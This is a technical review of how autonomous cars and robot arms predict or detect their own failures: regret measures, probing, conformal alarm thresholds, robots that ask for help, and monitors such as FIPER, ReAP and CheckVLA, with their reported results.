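A self-driving car also predicts how other road users will move, and many errors in these predictions are harmless. Wrongly expecting a distant vehicle to change lanes may not affect the car's best path, but wrongly expecting a stopped truck ahead to pull away may lead the car to hit it. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) proposes measuring the harm by regret, which is how much better the best action in hindsight would have been than the action the car took.

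The calculation replaces the car's predictions with what the other road users actually did, then scores each possible action again. In the standard version, the score is the planner's reward $R$, which counts such things as progress and collisions. The trouble is that a given difference in reward can be serious in one situation and minor in another. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, so that the regret of an action $\hat{a}$ lies between 0 and 1:

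$$\text{regret} = \max_a P(a) - P(\hat{a}), \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a')}}$$

In one simulated scene, a car hit a stopped truck that it had predicted would move. In another, the car swerved hard to avoid traffic at a junction. The two scenes scored almost the same on standard regret, at 11.4 and 11.7, but on the new version of regret the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

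Nakamura and colleagues applied several measures to 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The 20 drives with the largest prediction errors overlapped by only 35% with those the regret measures picked out, so most of the drives with the worst predictions were not those where better predictions would have helped most. Nakamura and colleagues also tried an earlier planner-aware measure by Farid and colleagues, which reports a failure when the car's reward is much lower than the planner expected. It flagged all 96 drives, probably because the prediction model had learned from real traffic and the simulated drivers behaved differently, which made the planner's expectations wrong in every drive.

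Regret can also help developers choose training data. Further training on the 20 highest-regret drives, out of 76 available, reduced the collision penalty by 65% in difficult test drives. Training on 20 random drives reduced it by about a third. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three difficult test drives.

Regret cannot serve as a live alarm, because calculating it requires knowing what the other road users went on to do. It could provide labels for training an alarm, which Nakamura and colleagues suggest as future work. These labels would still miss failures caused by a badly designed reward. If the reward penalizes passing close to a cyclist too lightly, a dangerous pass may have zero regret.

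### Does the driving network notice danger in time?

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined what two driving policies represent internally. One had learned by imitating human drivers, and the other by trial and error in simulation. The study used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity, to estimate where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide.

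Before collisions, the signal for the area around the other vehicle stayed weak until about the last second. This was clearest in the imitation policy. The other policy showed a similar pattern but had few collisions to analyse. An alarm based on this signal would come too late for a person to take over. The finding is compatible with the seven-second warnings in Kuhn's tests, since many disengagements happen in difficult traffic that is visible well in advance, while a collision may begin with a sudden movement. The collisions are also a biased sample, because a policy that detects a vehicle early will usually avoid it.

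Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal activity so that the probe read a different future position for another vehicle. They also included a third model, which predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. The car's planned path, as read by another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error policy and 40 of 64 for the third model. In most of these cases, they had introduced a false conflict to see whether the plan would adapt. They corrected a real misprediction in only 34 cases across the three models, and doing so often improved the plan.

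These results suggest that the policies use their predictions of other vehicles, so earlier and more accurate predictions could prevent some collisions as well as warn of them. But the policies also depended on traffic in ways that make little sense. When Jeon and colleagues removed every other vehicle from the simulation, which should have made driving easier, the cars left the road more often.

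## When should a robot raise an alarm or ask for help?

A robot should ask for help when the expected harm from failing outweighs the burden of asking. To apply this rule directly, the robot needs a trustworthy probability of failure, but many monitors output only a score that ranks runs from safer to riskier. With such a score, the designer can choose an acceptable error rate and use past runs to find the threshold that achieves it.

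### Weighing failure against the cost of asking

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot fails if it continues alone, $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of a failure, and $C_{\text{ask}}$ the cost of a request, including the person's time and the delay. Continuing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{fail}}$. If the person always prevents the failure, asking costs $C_{\text{ask}}$, so the robot should ask when

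$$p\,C_{\text{fail}} > C_{\text{ask}}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

Suppose each failure of a delivery robot costs 200 dollars, because someone has to drive out and fetch the robot, and each request to a remote operator costs 5 dollars. The robot should then ask for help whenever its probability of failure is above 2.5%.

If the robot still fails with probability $r$ after asking for help, the condition becomes $(p - r)\,C_{\text{fail}} > C_{\text{ask}}$. With $r = 1\%$, the delivery robot's threshold rises to 3.5%. A robot with a flat battery has a high $p$, but $r$ is just as high if the operator can only steer, so asking gains nothing. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a navigating robot that similarly estimates and compares the expected outcomes of continuing alone and of getting human help. The outcome with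 help can depend on the operator's expertise.

The costs also determine how many false alarms are acceptable. At the rates from Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, a robot that failed in 5% of runs would trigger about 80 alarms per 1,000 runs, 48 of them false, and the monitor would miss 18 failures. For the delivery robot, the alarms would cost 400 dollars and the missed failures 3,600, for a total of 4,000. This assumes every alarm comes in time and help always works. Never asking would cost 10,000 dollars, and asking on every run would cost 5,000. The monitor would therefore save money even though most of its alarms are false, provided that operators keep responding to them.

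### Setting a threshold from past runs

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold without turning scores into probabilities. The designer splits the data, using one part to train the monitor and keeping the other for calibration. To limit false alarms, the designer runs the finished monitor on $n$ successful calibration runs and records the highest score in each. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these calibration scores, where

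$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successful runs and an error rate of 10%, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new run exceeds it.

The formula works because of exchangeability, meaning that past and new cases could be swapped without changing the statistics. If the next successful run is exchangeable with the 19 past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in their combined ranking, assuming no ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This holds no matter how the scores are distributed or how well the monitor works.

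The calibration set must be large enough for the chosen error rate. With eight successful runs and a 10% error rate, the formula uses the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. A 10% error rate requires at least nine successful runs, and a 1% error rate at least 99.

Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Exchangeability generally fails when some runs happen in daylight and others at night, or when developers retrain the policy between runs. Some newer methods replace exchangeability with weaker assumptions.

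### A threshold that changes during a run

Failure scores can rise during a normal run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) reports that its scores were often lowest at the start. A single threshold high enough to avoid false alarms at the end of a run could miss an early warning, so several recent monitors for robot arms use a time-varying band, in which the threshold changes during the run.

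Römer and colleagues use some of the successful runs to calculate the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$, and the remaining runs to decide how far above the mean a score may go. In the simplest version of this calculation, each remaining run $i$ contributes one number, its largest rise above the mean:

$$D_i = \max_t \,\bigl(s_i(t) - \mu_t\bigr)$$

The designer sorts these numbers, picks the $k$-th smallest, $D_{(k)}$, where $k$ comes from the same formula as before, and sets the threshold at time $t$ to $\mu_t + D_{(k)}$. With 19 remaining runs and a 10% error rate, $k$ is again 18. More refined versions widen the band at times when successful runs vary more.

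Because each run contributes one number, a new successful run has at most a 10% chance of ever crossing the band. Calibrating each moment separately at 10% would not achieve this, because the chance of a false alarm grows over the run.

### What the band does not limit

A band calibrated on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that output random numbers would still meet a 10% limit on false alarms, but it would also raise an alarm in only about 10% of failed runs, missing the other 90%.

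When $\alpha$ is 10%, 10% of successful runs cross the band and trigger an alarm. The share of alarms that are false can be much higher when failures are rare, so an alarm does not mean that the run has a 90% chance of failing. *SAFE* (2025), which uses such a band to monitor VLAs, describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, a phrase that is easy to misread as the probability of failure.

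A designer who wants to limit missed failures has to calibrate on failed runs. With 19 failed runs, a fixed threshold at the second smallest peak score would miss at most 10% of new failures, provided they resemble the old ones. Collecting failures can be dangerous or expensive, and a threshold set this way would not guarantee any limit on false alarms.

### KnowNo and the robot that asks which bowl

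Conformal prediction can also limit wrong decisions when a person is available to correct them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

The language model generates four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the probability it assigns to each option's letter is used as its confidence in that option. Comparing single letters avoids a bias that arises when the options are sentences of different lengths.

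For calibration, Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the model's probability for the correct option. The rank formula uses these scores to set a threshold $\hat{q}$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. Suppose this cutoff is 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If only the plastic bowl reaches 0.2, the robot acts without asking.

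If the person always answers correctly, the plan can fail only when the robot has discarded the correct option, and calibration limits how often that happens. For tasks with several steps, the score is based on the lowest probability the model gives a correct option at any step, so the limit covers the whole task. KnowNo limits how often plans are wrong, but it doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. The monitor's band limits unnecessary alarms, with no limit on how many failures it misses.

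Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their probabilities sum to a chosen total. In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% success target and needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set at some success levels. In two experiments with real robots, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a success target of 75%, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

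| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets but needed a lot of help. In the sorting task, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and the language model, PaLM-2L, was often wrong without help. Ren and colleagues also substituted GPT-3.5 in the kitchen task, without running the robot. The plans still met the target, but the rate of help requests rose to 86%. A stronger model should need to ask fewer questions, except where the instruction leaves out what the person wants.

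The kitchen robot completed 76% of tasks even though 87% of its plans were correct, because it could not always carry them out. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers reliably.

### KnowNo's successors

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks or to drop the assumption that it can execute every plan. *LBAP* (2024) combined the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action was feasible. SayCan, a planner that predates KnowNo, had similarly combined language-model scores with learned estimates of what the robot could do in its current situation, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

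*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options in the set. The training penalises a wrong option that passes the cutoff only when the correct option has also passed, so the model learns to include the correct option before it learns to exclude wrong ones. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, this reduced requests from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of missions completed without any request rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Both models produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions, above the target, so some of the requests were probably unnecessary. The reduction was smaller at a stricter target of 96%, where requests fell from 14.4% to 13.3% of steps.

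*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses plans that the robot cannot execute. Its method, UPS, draws ten possible movement sequences from the robot's policy. A learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words and judges which ones match the instruction. Conformal prediction then keeps a set of these results, which may include "none of the above". If one result remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm.

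People intervened in 6% of steps when the robot used UPS to place a cup. The rate was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. For inserting a block, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues count each question as one step of intervention, which favours UPS if people take longer than one step to answer, but the figures also exclude the effort of constant watching. The guarantee also depends on accurate predictions, so an error in the prediction model can still make the robot choose a bad movement.

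A VLA can decide many times during one task whether to act or ask for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty about its outputs to trigger requests for help. It found conformal prediction useful as a baseline but concluded that VLAs need methods designed for sequences of decisions. Each request changes what happens next, so scores recorded with one threshold for asking may not show how well the robot would do with another.

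*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by testing every candidate threshold on a full set of calibration tasks. It accepts a threshold only if it produces so few failures that the result would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were at the allowed maximum. It then chooses the accepted threshold with the fewest requests for help. Suppose the limit is 20% failures and the designer tests ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, allowing a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any of them. A threshold then passes if it produces at most nine failures.

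In simulation, the system reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, with targets from 35% to 80%. It asked for help at 14% to 66% of decisions. For one VLA, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% with help at 49% of decisions. Asking equally often at random moments gave only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the requests. The helper was another trained policy, so these results do not show how well people would cope with such frequent requests.

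### Why an average guarantee does not cover this run

The 10% limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the sets of 19 calibration runs that the designer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. If the scores have no ties, the actual false-alarm rate will exceed 10% for about 42% of such sets and 20% for about 8% of them. Larger sets reduce this variation. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and also set a stricter calibration target, to be 99% sure of reaching the desired rate. By their formula, being 99% sure of an error rate below 15% with that many examples requires calibrating for about 11%.

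The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of runs. Suppose a robot does 80% of its work in bright rooms and 20% in dim ones. If its false-alarm rate is 2.5% in bright rooms and 40% in dim ones, the average is 10% and the guarantee holds, but an operator in a dim room would see false alarms at four times the stated limit. Similarly, a planner that succeeds 85% of the time overall could be nearly perfect on clear instructions and much worse on ambiguous ones.

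Designers can calibrate separately for bright and dim rooms, but they need enough runs in each, and the robot has to recognise which kind of room it is in. Even then, the conformal error rate is limited only on average within each group. It can't replace the probability that the current run will fail, which the cost-based rule requires.

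## How can a robot arm notice that a task is going wrong?

A monitor can compare a robot arm's sensor readings with those from successful runs and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold, but the choice of data to compare determines which failures the monitor can catch and how early. In tests, the best recent monitors catch most failures, though often only after the failure has begun.

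### Comparing sensed and expected signals

Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2018), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, monitored a robot that feeds people who need help eating. Their detector combined 17 signals from force, sound, vision and joint sensors. Fixed limits on each signal would work badly, because a force that is normal when the spoon reaches the mouth would be a sign of trouble on the way there.

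An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Park and colleagues used a recurrent variational autoencoder, which carries information forward from earlier moments and outputs an expected value and a spread for each signal. They trained it only on normal runs, so it reconstructs normal combinations of signals well and abnormal ones badly. If $x_t$ stands for the signals at time $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for their expected values and spreads, the anomaly score is

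$$\text{score}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid \mu_t, \sigma_t)$$

The score is high when the sensor readings are improbable given the reconstruction. Some stages are harder to reconstruct than others even in normal runs, so the threshold varies by stage. A second model estimates the usual score for the current stage from the autoencoder's compressed numbers, and the detector adds a fixed margin to get the threshold. Because the threshold depends on the state of the task rather than elapsed time, it should still fit if a person is slow to open their mouth.

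The researchers tested the detector on 1,555 feeding runs that included 12 types of anomaly. Its AUROC was 0.871, higher than those of five other detectors. But feeding is repetitive, and normal runs closely resemble each other.

### Monitors for learned policies

Many robot arms now use generative policies, which plan the next few moments of action by sampling at random from a learned distribution. The same camera image can lead to very different plans that all work, so there is no single normal run to compare with. Failed runs are also risky to collect and take many forms, so FAIL-Detect, Sentinel and FIPER are designed to need only successful ones.

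*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which turns a policy's inputs or outputs into a single number that measures how unusual they are. Its best-known score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn random noise into image features from successful runs. The monitor runs this network backwards on the features of each new image, which should produce typical noise, close to zero, if the image is familiar. The score is the squared distance from zero, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images.

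Römer and colleagues rebuilt this score and tested it on five tasks. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.69, but it ranged from 0.55 when a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block to 0.92 when a real robot pushed a chair.

STAC, the part of Sentinel that compares successive plans, looks for what *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* calls erratic failures. If a plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out eight before planning again, the old and new plans overlap for eight steps. STAC draws many possible plans each time and measures how much the old and new sets differ over those eight steps. It would miss a policy that steadily does the wrong thing, so Sentinel also needs its vision-language model. In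 the original 2024 paper on Sentinel, Agia and colleagues reported that the two detectors together caught 18% more failures than either one alone.

In tests by Römer and colleagues, STAC alone had an average balanced accuracy of 0.68 and did no better than guessing on a block-sorting task. Sorting offers many valid choices, and STAC can flag a switch between two good plans as erratic behaviour. The original version of STAC also adds up its scores from the start of the run. Römer and colleagues found that this improves accuracy mainly because failed runs last longer and so reach higher totals, which makes the alarm late.

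### FIPER's two conditions

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues developed, raises an alarm only if the observations are unusual and the policy's plans are highly uncertain.

FIPER uses two small networks to measure how unusual an observation is. Both take the policy's image features as input. The first has random, fixed weights, and the second is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. The score is the difference between their outputs, which is small for familiar input and larger for new input. Using the policy's features should make the score less sensitive to visual changes that don't affect the policy.

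To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of plans and calculates how widely the planned hand positions are scattered at each future step. It uses entropy instead of variance because two tight groups of plans can be a good sign. For example, half the plans might pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If each group falls into one bin of a histogram, the entropy is only 1 bit, even though the variance may be large. Plans spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins may have a smaller variance, but their entropy is 3 bits. The spread-out plans are more worrying because they don't cluster around any particular way of doing the task.

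FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image is less likely to trigger an alarm. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 across the five tasks. It did best on pushing the chair, at 0.96, and worst on sorting, at 0.66, where logpZO scored 0.67. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type using that method's results on the same five tasks.

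In the main result, FIPER predicted 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. The table shows how the results change with the threshold and with the rule for combining the two conditions. Alarm times are given as a share of the maximum run length, averaged over the failures that the monitor caught.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time |
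|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | Set separately at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both conditions | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both conditions | Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either condition | Set separately at each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either condition | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either condition | Constant, conformal | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The 91% comes from the threshold set separately at each moment, which does not limit false alarms over a whole run. The conformal thresholds are designed to keep that rate below a chosen limit. The researchers varied the limit between 1% and 10%, but the false-alarm rates were still 16% and 13%. One likely reason is that the test runs included altered objects and starting positions, which made them different from the calibration runs. FIPER also reused its training runs for calibration, which tends to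 set the threshold too low. And each of the two real-robot tasks had only ten calibration runs, too few for a conformal limit below about 9%.

If a robot failed in 5% of its runs and FIPER kept the rates in the table's top row, 1,000 runs would produce about 46 true alarms and 333 false ones. With the conformal band, they would produce 36 true alarms and 152 false ones.

### An unfamiliar scene is not a failure

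The main objection to monitors trained on successful runs is that they detect novelty rather than failure. A policy can often cope with a new tablecloth or a slightly larger block, and it can fail in a scene that looks just like its training data, for instance by closing the gripper a centimetre too far to the left. Römer and colleagues themselves note that a policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In their tests, an older novelty detector that measured the distance from clusters of familiar image features raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

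FIPER raises an alarm only when the scene is new and the robot's plans disagree with one another. With the conformal band, requiring both conditions instead of either one cut the share of successful runs wrongly flagged from 82% to 16%. It also reduced the share of failures caught from 98% to 72% and delayed the average alarm from 8% to 47% of the maximum run length. The looser rule's earlier alarms are worth little, because it also flagged most successful runs.

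The rule does not help with failures in familiar scenes, and it can make them harder to catch. If the gripper confidently closes in the wrong place, neither condition holds at first. The scene may become unusual once the object falls, but the rule still won't raise an alarm unless the robot's plans are also uncertain. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when either condition holds if a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

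Failures in which the robot's uncertainty is low appear to be common. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a kitchen robot and recorded the policy's uncertainty when it committed to a plan, along with a risk score based on whether the movements had their expected effects. The table divides the runs by whether each score was above its threshold.

| Policy uncertainty | Risk from unexpected effects | Share of runs | Share of all failures |
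|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 25.2% |
| High | Low | 14% | 10.2% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48.4% |
| High | High | 9% | 16.2% |

Almost half of the failures occurred in runs where the policy was confident but its movements had unexpected effects. Another quarter showed neither low confidence nor unexpected effects. A rule requiring both signals would have flagged only 16.2% of failures. FIPER uses a different pair of signals, so this figure doesn't measure its performance, but it shows how much a two-condition rule can miss when the signals often disagree.

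### Reading doubt from how a plan takes shape

*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) detects possible failures from the process that generates the robot's plan. Its policy starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step into a plan, increasing a learned quantity called energy. Training on human demonstrations also sets how much the energy should rise along the way. If a plan's energy rises differently, the policy may be near the limit of what it can do.

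Let $x_0$ be the initial noise, $x_k$ the plan after $k$ adjustments and $\hat{x}$ the final plan after $K$ adjustments. The score averages the gap between the actual and the expected energy still to be gained:

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|\frac{E(\hat{x}) - E(x_k)}{\lVert \hat{x} - x_0\rVert^2} - C(\tau_k)\right|$$

Here $E$ is the energy given the current camera images and instruction, $\tau_k$ is how far the plan has moved from the noise towards its final form, and $C(\tau_k)$ is the remaining rise set during training. When the score stays above a threshold for several plans in a row, an expert takes over. The expert's recovery becomes training data for the next version of the policy.

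This method doesn't need failed runs or a second model, and it doesn't treat novelty in itself as a warning. However, developers can't add it to a finished policy without retraining that policy to use an energy. The retraining did not seem to harm performance. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the EqC policy succeeded in 94.0% of runs, against 93.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. One weakness is that the score uses the policy's own final plan as its reference point, so a policy that moves smoothly towards a wrong plan could get a low score.

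### Forecasting the result of a movement

Several monitors from 2026 use a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after a given movement. This could help detect failures that occur in familiar scenes when the policy's uncertainty is low, because the monitor assesses the movement's effect instead of that uncertainty.

ReAP, a monitor by Liu and colleagues, evaluates a movement before the arm carries it out. Its detector compresses camera images into a short list of features and computes a risk score from them. A second network uses those features and the proposed movements to predict the features up to ten steps ahead. The detector's final layer then scores the predicted features in the same way as the real ones. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

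Unlike FIPER, ReAP learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Every moment of a successful run gets a risk label of 0, while the label in a failed run rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when each failure began.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the proposed movements matter by replacing them with movements from another run of the same task. The forecast's combined score for accuracy and earliness fell from 0.683 to 0.618 (a useless monitor scores 0.5), so the forecasts depend on what the arm is about to do. Forecasting added only 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy itself needed. FIPER took 225 milliseconds in total because it has to draw many plans.

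### Do forecasts give earlier warnings?

In tests of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, on the LIBERO tasks, ReAP warned earlier than most of the alternatives. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began, then measured the average gap between that moment and the alarm as a share of the run's length. The average covers only failures that the monitor caught. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published hit rates and balanced accuracies.

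| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% before the failure began |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% after |
| OpenVLA | FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | 30% | 24% | 7% after |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 5% before |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 18% after |
| π0 | FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | 84% | 12% | 10% after |
| π0 | STAC | 94% | 78% | 8% before |

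STAC warned even earlier on π0, but it raised an alarm in 78% of successful runs. On the same policy, ReAP warned before the failure began and had the fewest false alarms in the table, but it also caught the fewest failures. FIPER mostly detected failures instead of predicting them. The comparison is not entirely fair to FIPER, especially on OpenVLA. That policy normally outputs one fixed action at a time, so the researchers had to generate artificial variation to calculate FIPER's uncertainty score.

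Forecasting probably explains only part of ReAP's early warning. On OpenVLA, ReAP forecast only one step ahead, yet its average lead was about 43 of the 535 steps in a failed run. On π0, a ten-step forecast gave almost the same alarm times as a one-step forecast, and forecasts of 20 or 30 steps gave slightly later ones. The training labels made a much bigger difference. When Liu and colleagues labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure, instead of letting the label rise, the average alarm on OpenVLA came 95% of the way through the run instead of 45%, counting missed failures as 100%. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from learning which scenes tend to precede failure.

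The forecast's effect on accuracy also depended on the policy. At one threshold setting, the forecast alone caught 58 of 75 OpenVLA failures and the detector caught 45, with about the same number of false alarms. On π0, the forecast caught 42 of 60 failures and the detector caught 47.

In 40 test runs of each of three real tasks with a two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. FIPER matched it on the cubes but did little better than guessing on the cloth. The robot recorded the alarms without acting on them, so the tests could not show whether the warnings came early enough to save the task. ReAP also needs examples of failed runs, which could limit where it can be used. On three simulated tasks it had not trained on, its combined score was only 0.57.

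### Checking a forecast against what happened

CheckVLA uses its forecasts differently. Its policy commits to 50 movements at a time, which takes about five seconds, and normally ignores new camera images until they are finished. If an object slips from the gripper after one second, the arm continues as if it were still holding it. CheckVLA's world model predicts the image features for the next few steps from the latest image and the movements still to come. As each new image arrives, the monitor compares it with the prediction. Let $d_t$ be the difference, and let $\mu^{(\ell)}$ and $\sigma^{(\ell)}$ be the average and spread of such differences in successful runs for a prediction made $\ell$ steps earlier. The monitor uses the standardised difference

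$$\tilde{d}_t = \frac{d_t - \mu^{(\ell)}}{\sigma^{(\ell)}}$$

so that predictions further ahead, which are naturally less accurate, don't cause more alarms. A small network then looks for differences that persist or grow, since a moment of contact or a blocked camera can cause a brief mismatch.

This kind of alarm can only come after something has gone wrong, so it needs to come while the robot can still recover. In Liu and colleagues' simulated tests of CheckVLA, an alarm counted as timely if the policy could start new movements while recovery was still possible. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, CheckVLA gave timely alarms for 77.9% of failures. The figure was 48.6% for a version whose world model did not receive the planned movements, so many of the unexpected changes were hard to recognise in time without knowing what the arm was trying to do.

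After an alarm, the policy replaces the rest of its plan. The complete system succeeded in 36.1% of tasks, compared with 27.6% for a policy that replanned at regular intervals about as often. Better timing accounted for 3.9 percentage points of the 8.5-point difference. The rest came from better ways of revising the plan and from a memory of completed steps.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, checked forecasts without training on any failed runs. Their world model learns which image features normally appear four steps after a short stretch of video, given the commanded movements. The monitor then runs the model backwards from the observed features, much as logpZO does, to measure how improbable they were. This can reveal a needle slipping from the gripper even if each image looks ordinary on its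 own.

The monitor was tested on four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Two were in simulation and two were on a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue. The tests included 320 failed runs, covering 20 types of failure, and 80 successful runs. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in two of the successful runs. An adapted logpZO score caught 61.9% with the same number of false alarms. FIPER's novelty and uncertainty scores, each used alone, caught 42.2% and 29.4%.

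The researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or covering the image with simulated blood. The monitor detected 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Simulated blood on the image took 0.07 seconds to detect, while a needle in an unusual starting position took 3.44 seconds.

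The monitor's success depended more on how it used its world model than on having one. Huang and colleagues tried two other failure scores with the same model. The model's uncertainty about its forecast caught only 4.1% of failures, and the distance between the forecast and the result caught 19.7%. A good outcome can still differ from the forecast when several outcomes are possible. The camera's position also mattered. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the full monitor caught only 46.2% of failures, probably because the tip of the instrument, where most failures begin, was harder to see.

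## Does a robot policy's own network show that it is about to fail?

A policy's hidden states, the numbers its network computes while choosing a movement, often show that a run is going wrong. The probabilities the policy assigns to its movements are a much weaker signal. A vision-language model can also judge from video whether a run is failing, without access to the policy, but the best one in a large 2026 comparison was wrong about one time in four.

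FIPER uses image features from inside the policy, but only to measure how unusual a scene is. With recordings of failed runs, researchers can train a classifier to predict success or failure directly from the policy's hidden states.

### Confidence in the next movement

Some VLAs choose movements much as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA splits each movement into seven dimensions, such as the rotation of the wrist and the opening of the gripper. It divides each dimension into bins and picks the most probable bin. The average probability of the chosen bins gives a simple measure of confidence:

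$$c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k\, p^{(d)}_k$$

Here $p^{(d)}_k$ is the probability of bin $k$ in dimension $d$. OpenVLA learned these probabilities by imitating demonstrations, so they describe which movement should come next, not whether the task will succeed.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether this confidence matches the success rate anyway. They ran four VLAs on the simulated LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs per task set, and mostly measured confidence before the first movement. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower calibration error on the task sets where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend, possibly because their probabilities refer to compressed codes for movements instead of single dimensions of movement.

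A policy that is about 90% confident everywhere will look well calibrated wherever it succeeds 90% of the time. Zollo and Zemel checked for this effect and found that it explained only part of the trend.

In all six OpenVLA settings examined, calibration also changed during a run. It improved sharply until about the halfway point, then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed run, the policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task is already lost. In one simulated run, confidence dropped sharply before the gripper reached a wine bottle and knocked it over, so an alarm could have prevented the accident. In another run, confidence dropped during a grasp and the robot succeeded anyway. A robot also can't identify the halfway point during a run, because it depends on when the run will end.

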